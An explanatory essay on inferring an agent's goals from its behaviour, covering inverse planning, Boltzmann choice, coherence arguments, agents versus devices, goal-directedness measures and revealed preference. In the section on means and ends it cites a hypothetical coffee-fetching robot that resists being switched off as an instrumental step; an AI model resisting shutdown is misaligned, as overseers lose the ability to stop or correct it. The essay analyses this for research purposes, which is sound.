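# How an agent's goals can be inferred from its behaviour

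## What is being inferred when we infer a goal?

Goal inference is the attempt to use a record of an agent's behaviour to work out what it is trying to bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Economists infer a shopper's ranking of products from her purchases, a method called revealed preference. Psychologists study how people infer each other's goals in everyday life, as part of theory of mind. Computer scientists write programs that compute which goals would explain observed actions, using methods called inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning.

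Suppose a walker passes café A and enters café B, farther down the same street. Several explanations fit what someone watching from across the street would see. The most obvious is that she likes B better. She may instead believe, rightly or wrongly, that A is shut. She may have gone to B every morning for a year and no longer think about it. She may have been looking at her phone and missed A. Or she may be meeting colleagues who voted for B, though she voted for A.

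The watcher can record the walker's *behaviour*, which here is the passing and the entering. Her *policy* is a complete rule for what she would do, or how likely she would be to do each thing, in every situation, including those that never come up. Her *beliefs* are what she takes to be true of the world, and they can come in degrees (she might be 80% sure that A is open). Her *goal* is what she acts to bring about. Her *decision process* is whatever turns the goal and the beliefs into behaviour, such as careful comparison, habit, a rule of thumb or, for a group, a vote.

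### Working backwards from behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on its goal, its beliefs, the options available to it and how it makes decisions. An observer sees the behaviour, usually knows something about the options, and tries to infer the goal. Economists use a version of this scheme that explains choices by preferences, beliefs and constraints. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends their version as a sensible but limited way to explain and predict choices.

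Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared the backward step to vision. Computer graphics goes from a scene to an image, and seeing goes from the image back to the scene. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and understanding someone's actions runs the planning in reverse. They wrote the reversal as an instance of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

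The left side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The last factor is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The middle factor is how likely those actions would be if the agent had that goal, which depends on the agent's decision process. Supposing that she wants to be in B doesn't make any particular step likely unless the observer also assumes something about how she acts on what she wants.

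That formula has no separate term for beliefs, because the 2009 model assumes that the agent sees its whole surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that shows why beliefs matter. A student leaves his office looking for lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, though there was none in the scene. His destination alone would suggest that he most wanted Korean food.

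The same behaviour can also fit different preferences, depending on the agent's surroundings. In a task from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), an agent leaves a room with a Chinese restaurant in it, walks far enough to see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then comes back and goes to the Chinese one. This fits a strong preference for Japanese food if the Japanese restaurant was closed, but no strong preference if it was open.

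The inference is underdetermined because any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states, as Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places, some of which a pedestrian might wrongly believe closed, and trained a neural network to recover preferences and beliefs from the routes. Even when it was given the pedestrians' actual beliefs as answers during training, the network scored only 33.3% at identifying the false ones (measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms). Guessing that every pedestrian believes everything is open scores zero, so the routes carried some information about belief, but not much.

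### Goals, means and side effects

When the walker enters B, she opens a door, drinks an espresso and gets her shoes wet on the way, and the owner makes a sale. Only some of these outcomes are her goals. A *final* goal is something she wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is something she brings about because it leads to a final one. Opening the door, for example, leads to the espresso, which may itself be a means of staying awake through a meeting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. We can tell that these steps are means because the robot could skip any of them that was certain to happen anyway.

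The same idea gives a test for side effects. On this account, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so the money was his goal. He would still light the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he foresaw it. Similarly, if the walker would be just as happy to stop at A if it served B's espresso, then the espresso was what she went to B for. A guarantee that her shoes would also get wet on the way to A would not make A more appealing to her, so the wet shoes were a side effect.

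The simple test fails when someone acts for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Their refined version looks for a smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good. This set includes all three benefits but not the charity newsletter she also starts receiving. Both versions depend on the agent's policy, specifically what she would do in a situation that did not occur, and observing one walk seldom reveals this.

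Means create a further ambiguity, because one means can serve several ends. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum mention a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which helps with both the frittata and the soufflé. An agent may also keep pursuing a means when the end no longer requires it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal square. The model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Evidently, the model had fetched the key mostly to open the door. The remaining pick-ups could reflect a weak goal of having keys or a mistake about what the task required, and we can't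 tell which from the pick-up rate alone.

### Writing a goal down

There are two common ways to state a goal precisely. The first is a set of *target states*. For example, the walker's goal is to be in B, and she pursues it until she gets there. The second is a *reward function* or *utility function*, a rule that gives each state, action or outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's basic model uses a target state, with a small penalty for every step until the agent arrives. The food-truck model gives each truck its own number and subtracts a penalty for walking.

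Both fit inside a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting over time. It has four main parts:

- *States*: everything relevant about the situation at one moment. Here, where the walker is and which cafés are open.
- *Actions*: what she can do in each state, such as walk on or go in.
- *Transitions*: how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Going in at an open door puts her inside, and trying a locked one leaves her on the pavement.
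- *Rewards*: a number for what she gains or loses at each step.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. In golf, another of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's examples, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and the action is a choice of club and shot. Each stroke has a reward of −1, and the transitions are uncertain because no golfer fully controls where the ball lands. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the agent cannot see the whole state, the model is called *partially observable* and represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities over the states it might be in.

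To see what the second way of writing a goal adds, suppose that in the café case sitting in A is worth 3 to the walker, sitting in B is worth 5, and each block she walks subtracts 1. A is one block away and B is two. The *value* of an action is the total reward she can expect from it and whatever follows, so stopping at A has value 2 and going on to B has value 3. If B were two blocks farther away, going on to it would have value 1, and she would stop at A. An observer who had written her goal as "be in B" would still expect her to keep walking to B.

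### Four decision processes, one step

*Exact maximising* is the simplest process. The walker takes the action with the highest value, so with the numbers above she goes to B every time. An observer who knows that she maximises and what her options are can infer from her walk that B, even with the extra block, is worth at least as much to her as A, but not how much more.

Real agents waver, and the usual way to allow for it is *Boltzmann choice*, also called softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

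$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta V(a)}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calls $\beta$ the rationality parameter or inverse temperature. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the same formula with another letter in place of $\beta$, and explains that the agent chooses at random when this parameter is zero and always picks the highest-value action when it is infinite.

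With $\beta = 1$, a walker who values B at 3 and A at 2 enters B about 73% of the time, while a walker with those values swapped enters B about 27% of the time. Seeing a walker enter B therefore raises the odds that she has the first set of values rather than the second by a factor of about 2.7. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on $\beta$, which the observer has to assume. With $\beta = 5$ the factor is about 148, and with $\beta = 0$ it is 1, so the observer learns nothing.

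People seem to assume different values of $\beta$ on different occasions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum fitted $\beta$ to the judgements of participants who watched animated "aliens" move through mazes, and the best fit was lower in their second experiment than in their first. They suggest this may be partly because the instructions told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. Boltzmann noise also covers only slips that scatter around the best action, with bigger slips rarer. It doesn't cover systematic errors, such as when a walker always misses A because she always checks her phone on that corner. Evans and colleagues warn that an observer can easily mistake such an error for a preference.

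*Satisficing* means taking the first option one finds that is good enough. A walker who finds café A below her standard and café B above it stops at B without considering whether a third café would be better.

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *habit* from planning. A habitual system stores how much reward each action has brought and favours those that brought the most, while a planning system uses a model of what leads to what. Habit takes little computation but adapts slowly to change. In a study by Adams that the paper recounts, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter later paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats then stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats carried on. Similarly, if a walker acts from habit, her step into B is evidence that B used to reward her, but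 she may now prefer A.

Observers appear to underrate this possibility. Gershman and colleagues showed people an agent taking the same route home either two or eight times, then opened a shortcut. After two repetitions, 94% of participants predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86% did. Yet in an earlier virtual-maze study that they cite for comparison, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened.

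All four processes can put the walker in B, and the observer records the same step each time. But what the observer can infer from the step about her ranking of the cafés depends on which process produced it.

### What an inferred goal is for

How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred goal. One use is to predict what the agent will do in places where nobody has yet watched it. In their third experiment, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 23 people an agent's paths through a maze, some of which kept detouring through the same spot, and asked which way it would go from a new starting point. The predictions of a model that could infer a subgoal at that spot matched people's answers closely (a cross-validated correlation of 0.96), while those of a model that allowed only a single fixed goal showed almost no correlation with them (−0.03).

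It carries over less well if the beliefs are wrong. In Doering and colleagues' simulation, removing the part of the network that inferred beliefs changed the accuracy of its destination forecasts by less than one percentage point, so beliefs hardly mattered in familiar surroundings. They can matter more in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that picks treatments to maximise a known measure of patient outcomes and has learned exactly what each treatment does in its usual patients. The paper then considers patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models of the disease fit everything observed so far but favour opposite treatments for these patients. The AI could have either model, so an observer who knows its goal still cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

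A second use is *explanation*. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain why a walker had taken a roundabout route to a vegetarian café, on a map where a noodle shop along the way was closed. One participant wrote that the walker had been heading for the noodle shop, found it shut and settled for the café. Others explained the same route differently, saying he was avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route. Whether such explanations describe something real inside the agent is disputed. Dietrich and List (2012) contrast two views in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. One holds that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. The other, which Dietrich and List call the dominant orthodoxy in economics, holds that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe how people are disposed to behave.

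People also infer goals in order to help. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that humans can recognise a goal even from actions that fail, which lets them step in. A passer-by who sees the walker rattle A's locked door can tell her about B. A record of outcomes is nearly useless for this, because the walker did not get the outcome she wanted.

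Finally, people use inferred goals to judge *responsibility*. The law distinguishes direct intent, which covers what someone wanted to bring about, from indirect intent, which also covers almost certain side effects. Bob's liability for Alice's car may therefore depend on which notion applies. Responsibility also depends on beliefs. Ward and colleagues retell a case from the philosophical literature in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, nervously loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intentionally kill him.

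The decision process affects blame too. Gershman and colleagues told participants about a man in a new job who knows that his office doorknob jams if he turns it counter-clockwise. He turns it that way anyway and traps a co-worker for the day. Participants' average blame rating, out of 100, was 69 when his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 48 when they turned counter-clockwise, in which case habit could explain the slip. Very few participants in either case thought he had meant to trap anyone.

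## When does attributing a goal explain behaviour rather than restate it?

When we predict or explain what an agent does, or help or blame it, we assume that it has a goal. A stone rolling downhill presumably has none, and we learn nothing from being told that it wants to reach the valley. It is hard to say exactly how the stone differs from a person walking there, though, because some utility function fits the stone's behaviour perfectly.

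### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah drew attention to a simple way of constructing one. Take the complete record of what the agent did, its history $h^*$, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{for every other history} \end{cases}$$

An observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour by giving 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. By that function the agent behaved optimally, because no other behaviour would have got a higher utility. If a woman walks past café A and enters café B, for example, the function gives 1 to that exact walk and 0 to every other walk. If she had gone into A instead, the observer could have written a different function that fitted just as well. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that any history is consistent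 with an agent maximising some utility function.

Knowing the agent's whole policy doesn't help. Shah's version of the function gives 1 at each step where the agent does what its policy prescribes and 0 at every other step, so every policy is optimal for some function. One of Shah's examples is a robot that merely twitches. We can imagine that a random number generator drives its motors. The robot perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to those exact twitches, but it isn't trying to twitch. It would do nothing to stop someone switching it off, and if it broke down, the function that fitted its behaviour would be one that gave 1 to breaking down at that moment.

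"She maximises some utility function" would be true of the walker whatever she did. It can't be used to predict tomorrow's walk, because nobody can fill in tomorrow's part of the function until tomorrow is over. The previous section's function, with its three numbers for A, B and each block walked, implies that she would stop at A if B were two blocks farther away. If she walked on to B anyway, the function would be wrong.

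Shah was objecting to an argument about advanced AI by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held that sufficiently optimised agents will appear *coherent*. An incoherent agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Shah argued that this result is too weak to show that the agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

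Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, looked for a version of coherence that observed behaviour could violate. Suppose someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If her preferences are about where she is, they are circular and have cost her $150. But her preferences may be about whole journeys, and she may simply like round trips. Once we allow preferences of that kind, Shah's construction applies and no behaviour is incoherent.

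Requiring preferences to concern only the state of the world at a moment excludes some ordinary goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and the state of the world in any single year doesn't show whether she has succeeded. Even with this requirement, preferences rule out very little behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself, and so can an agent with strange enough beliefs. People also never return to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so her last choice was not between the same things as her first.

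An observer who decides that the sunburn doesn't matter is judging which differences people care about, and the coherence theorems don't supply that judgement. Ngo therefore preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement. He later doubted that the post's two definitions were useful, but still agreed with its overall argument.

### Better than a mechanical description

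The main reply to Shah is that the construction works, but attributing a goal explains behaviour only if it predicts the behaviour better, or describes it more briefly, than an account of the mechanism does. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that lists its twitches, or with one that encodes the same list as a utility function and adds a planner to maximise it. The second program is longer and makes the same predictions, so the goal explains nothing. Attributing a goal to a chess program does help. Someone who knows only that it plays to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, and would need a great deal of work to get the same prediction from the code.

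This way of thinking comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances that an observer can take towards a system:

- *The physical stance* predicts from physical make-up and the laws of physics. For a chess computer, this means following voltages through circuits.
- *The design stance* assumes that the parts do what they are there to do. The observer can ignore the voltages and reason about the program's routines.
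- *The intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer works out which move would be best for a player who knows the position and wants to win.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, whatever is going on inside it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Physics explains a thrown stone better than a goal does, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description "heat when it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The third example is a game-playing computer, which the paper illustrates with the Go program AlphaGo. One of AlphaGo's neural networks plays well by reacting to the position,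 without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of this network than the mechanical one, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Shah had a reservation about this reply too. Many people without technical knowledge can best predict a laptop's behaviour by treating it as pursuing some goal, because they don't know how it works. An engineer would predict it better from the laptop's design. So whether the intentional stance predicts best depends on who is predicting and what the alternatives are, and Dennett gave no scale for comparing those alternatives.

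### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues supply a scale by turning the choice of stance into a comparison between two classes of hypothesis. They leave out the design stance. A *device* is a rule that goes directly from what the system has observed and done so far to its next action. An *agent* is a utility function plus a planner that usually takes a best action for that function and occasionally slips. The observer starts with even odds between the two classes and applies Bayes' rule:

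$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all the agents being considered, and $M_d$ is the same average over all the devices. Both averages can be weighted. In the general theory, a hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. This *simplicity prior* gives the trivial utility function very little weight. Listing 66 moves in four possible directions takes 132 bits, so a goal that contains the list starts with a weight of about $2^{-132}$. "Reach the blue balloon" takes far fewer bits, so it starts with a much larger weight.

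The experiments are simpler than the theory. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon. A device responds to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 situations and more than $10^{14}$ fixed rules. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two classes, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A lower value means a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

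| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Walking until it meets a wall, then turning | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Changing course between balloons, one goal allowed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing course between balloons, goal may switch | 64.5 | 30.3 |
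| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Circling favours a device over an agent by more than 200 million to one, because the triangle keeps meeting the same few situations and responds to each in the same way, while an agent heading for any balloon would have to make constant mistakes to move like this. Going straight to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to one. The roundabout route also favours an agent, although it took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, because the triangle would be unlikely to end up at a balloon that hard to reach without aiming for it.

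Two of the other results depend on which goals the researchers allowed. Avoiding walls is a natural goal to attribute to the wall-follower, but it wasn't on the list, so the experiment doesn't show that treating the wall-follower as a device explains its path better than that goal would. When the triangle changes course between balloons, whether it is classed as an agent or a device depends on whether agents are allowed to change goals.

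The simplicity prior runs into a problem if the devices include every possible program. Some of those programs are planners, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planner of fixed length to its description. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length. But they warn that if computing time is counted for devices and not for agents' planning, everything may start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest penalising agents more heavily for long goals, for instance by counting every bit of the goal twice. This correction is reasonable, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large it should be.

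The researcher Vanessa Kosoy defines *goal-directed intelligence* in a way that takes computation into account. A policy has at least $g$ units of it if, for some goal and some set of starting beliefs about the world, every policy that does at least as well at that goal, judged by those beliefs, is at least $g$ more complex than the goal and the beliefs together. One version of the definition measures complexity only by the length of descriptions, and another also counts time and memory.

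Chess shows why counting computation might matter. The rules and the aim fit on a page, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish the calculation. If we count computation as well as program length, playing that well takes far more than stating the goal, so $g$ is large. With the trivial utility function, the goal already contains the whole policy, so copying it out adds almost no program length or computation, and $g$ is about zero.

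Kosoy's definition gives higher scores to more competent agents, so a novice may score much lower than a champion even if both want to win just as much. The definition is also hard to apply, and Kosoy listed how much computation is needed to calculate $g$ for a given policy among the open problems.

### Better than a guess

The last row of the table shows a gap in the comparison between agents and devices. For 100 random steps, the formula gives a 92% probability of a device, but only because the agent hypothesis scored worse. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score $100 \times \ln 4$, or about 138.6, which is better than either class.

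*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the uniform guess as its baseline. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a goal predicts the agent's behaviour than the uniform guess does. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it turns one way or the other. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

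The first step is to say what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, without assuming that it always succeeds. Suppose it gets the cheese 90% of the time. Many policies have that result. It might, for example, always turn correctly when the cheese is on the right and do so only 80% of the time when it is on the left. But the goal gives no reason for favouring the right. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves a given average utility $u$, so that the prediction contains the goal, the level of success and nothing else. The standard measure of randomness is *entropy*, and the problem in each situation is to

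$$\text{maximise } -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a) = u, \quad \sum_a \pi(a) = 1$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. Attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the first constraint and set the derivative to zero. The result is $\log \pi(a) = \beta U(a) + \text{constant}$, or

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann choice rule from the previous section, derived here from the principle of avoiding unnecessary assumptions. Each level of success corresponds to a different value of $\beta$.

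The second step is to score these predictions. For each $\beta$, take the average logarithm of the probability that $\pi_\beta$ gives to what the mouse actually does, and subtract the same average for a uniform guess. The measure is the best score that any $\beta$ achieves:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, and base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. For a series of decisions, the total is the sum of the terms, with $U(a)$ replaced by a value that accounts for later steps.

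Now take the mouse that turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to turning towards it. The score is $0.9\log_2 q + 0.1\log_2(1-q) + 1$, where the 1 comes from subtracting the score of a guess between two options. This is highest at $q = 0.9$, which corresponds to $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, and so

$$\text{MEG} = 0.9 \times (-0.152) + 0.1 \times (-3.322) + 1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

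A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that turns at random scores 0. The mouse in the paper's example succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. If a mouse makes ten turns, nine of them towards the cheese, the cheese-seeking model makes that record about 40 times as probable as coin-flipping does.

Because $\beta$ can vary, the units of utility don't matter. If the cheese were worth twice as much, half the $\beta$ would give the same prediction. If $\beta$ were fixed, doubling the utilities would make the same flawless mouse look more goal-directed. But $\beta$ can also be negative, so a mouse that turns away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, the same as one that turns towards it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since neither mouse's record is likely to be an accident, and mention that one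 could put a minus sign on the score of an agent that does worse than chance.

When the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the best score over a whole class of utility functions. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, that class can include a trivial function that rewards exactly what the agent does, so every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. To avoid this, the observer chooses *target variables* that exclude the actions, such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese, and considers only utility functions of those variables. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so according to the paper, measuring how goal-directed the model is towards that text would not be very informative.

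The measure does not reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. If the walker's choices affect how awake she is in her meeting only through whether she drinks an espresso, she scores at least as high for drinking espresso as for being awake.

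### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid called CliffWorld. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square towards it. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for landing on the cliff and −1 for landing on any other square.

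The first experiment used policies that were optimal apart from a fixed rate of random slips. As the slip rate rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 (in natural logarithms), and at 90% it was almost zero, as one would hope. But with the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find, the policy with 10% slips scored 26.1, so some other function predicted this policy far better than the true reward did. The likely reason is that Boltzmann agents seldom make serious mistakes, while these policies were as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. A function that penalises such slips only lightly would fit them better. If so, the search favoured the wrong goal because it relied on the wrong model of error.

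The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and four. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The overall fall makes sense, because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well, but this doesn't explain the small rise at the end. The scores for the best-fitting function stayed between 32 and 36. Even with four goal squares, the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest ones, so it looked like an agent that wanted only those. With one square, the best-fitting function scored 34.3, less than the true reward. This is possible because the search may miss the best function and so give only a lower bound.

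### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the measure by altering the mouse's surroundings, first by removing the cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They object that, unless the definition is qualified, an agent will count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

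The original paper shows that an agent scores zero for any utility function that its decisions have no causal effect on. In the empty maze, every policy gets the same utility, so the most random policy that gets it is the uniform guess. The score measures improvement over the uniform guess, so it is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that this result also covers a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, but reply that zero is also the highest score available in these cases, so every behaviour ties for most goal-directed. This isn't much of a problem if we read the score as an amount of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A score of zero then means that the empty maze gives no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

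The proposition doesn't help with a mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese in the maze. The mouse might search every corner methodically, and most people would say it was looking for food. Its score for getting cheese is still zero, because the calculation uses the actual maze rather than the mouse's beliefs about it. The student in the food-truck experiment would also score zero for getting Mexican food, since there was no Mexican truck to find.

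Next, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They say that whether the proposition applies depends on how we model the situation. The mouse's turn does affect its route to the hole, even if every route has the same utility. The definition handles this case better than the proposition. If all actions have equal utility, the Boltzmann formula gives them equal probabilities at every $\beta$, so the score is zero however we draw the causal diagram. But if the observer records which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always turns left scores a full bit for entering from the left. Whether the mouse has a goal therefore seems to depend on whether the observer chose to record the side.

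A related objection is that behaviour may not reveal how specific a goal is. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or keep it for later, or may only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we can tell a goal with a given list of conditions from one with an extra condition. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation observed, no score based on that behaviour can separate them. This problem arose in CliffWorld even though the researchers knew the true reward, since the policies for the larger goals also fitted a narrower one.

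The final example adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and responds to what the other does, and they choose at the same moment. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, and the method requires a diagram without loops. Game theory offers ways around this, but the observer has to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Single moves also become harder to interpret. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. An observer could treat the second mouse's habits as a fixed part of the first one's surroundings, which is reasonable as long as the second mouse doesn't change them in response to the first.

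Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They argue that a score measures how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, and that several goals can be equally good descriptions if each predicts well in its own context. They would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, but they accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

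The researchers they criticise would agree with much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables among the limitations of their measure. But the score is not arbitrary, because once the observer has chosen the options, the outcomes that count and the baseline, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, which can be zero. Two people may disagree about whether the mouse at the black hole has a goal while agreeing about everything it does, because only one of them kept track of the side it went in from.

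## What do choices reveal if the agent always takes its best option?

The simplest assumption about how an agent decides is that it always takes its best option. Economists have studied what this assumption implies since the 1930s, mainly for shoppers with a budget. Computer scientists took up a similar problem around 2000, for agents whose actions affect what they can do later. In both cases, many different goals usually fit the same behaviour.

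### Shopping on a budget

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that most economists thought nobody could measure utility, and that Samuelson wanted to rely only on observable choices. He proposed that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she ranks the first above the second.

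This ranking makes sense only if her choices don't contradict each other. Samuelson's condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that if she buys bundle $x$ when she could have afforded a different bundle $y$, she never buys $y$ when she can afford $x$.

Suppose Nora spends $10 a week on coffees and buns. In the first week a coffee costs $1 and a bun costs $2, and she buys 2 coffees and 4 buns. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 4 coffees and 2 buns. Her second purchase would have cost only $8 in the first week, so she could have afforded it then but chose the other. Her first purchase would also have cost $8 in the second week. Each week's choice implies that she prefers that week's purchase to the other, so her choices violate the axiom.

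If Nora always prefers having more, she can't explain her choices by saying she likes the two purchases equally. In the first week, she could have bought her second week's 4 coffees and 2 buns and spent the remaining $2 on another bun. She turned down those 4 coffees and 3 buns, so her first purchase must be strictly better than her second. By the same argument about the second week, her second purchase must be strictly better than her first.

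Omar has the same budget and faces the same prices. He buys 4 coffees and 3 buns in the first week, then 3 coffees and 4 buns in the second. Each purchase would have cost $11 in the other week, so he could afford only one of the two each week. His choices are consistent, but they don't show which purchase he prefers.

The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, and it can miss a contradiction that takes three. Suppose someone has $2 a day to spend on a drink:

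| Day | Coffee | Tea | Juice | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Coffee |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | Tea |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | Juice |

A shopper chooses coffee over tea one day, tea over juice the next, and juice over coffee on the third. No two of these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she can't afford coffee on the day she buys tea, tea on the day she buys juice, or juice on the day she buys coffee. But no ranking of the three drinks fits all her choices.

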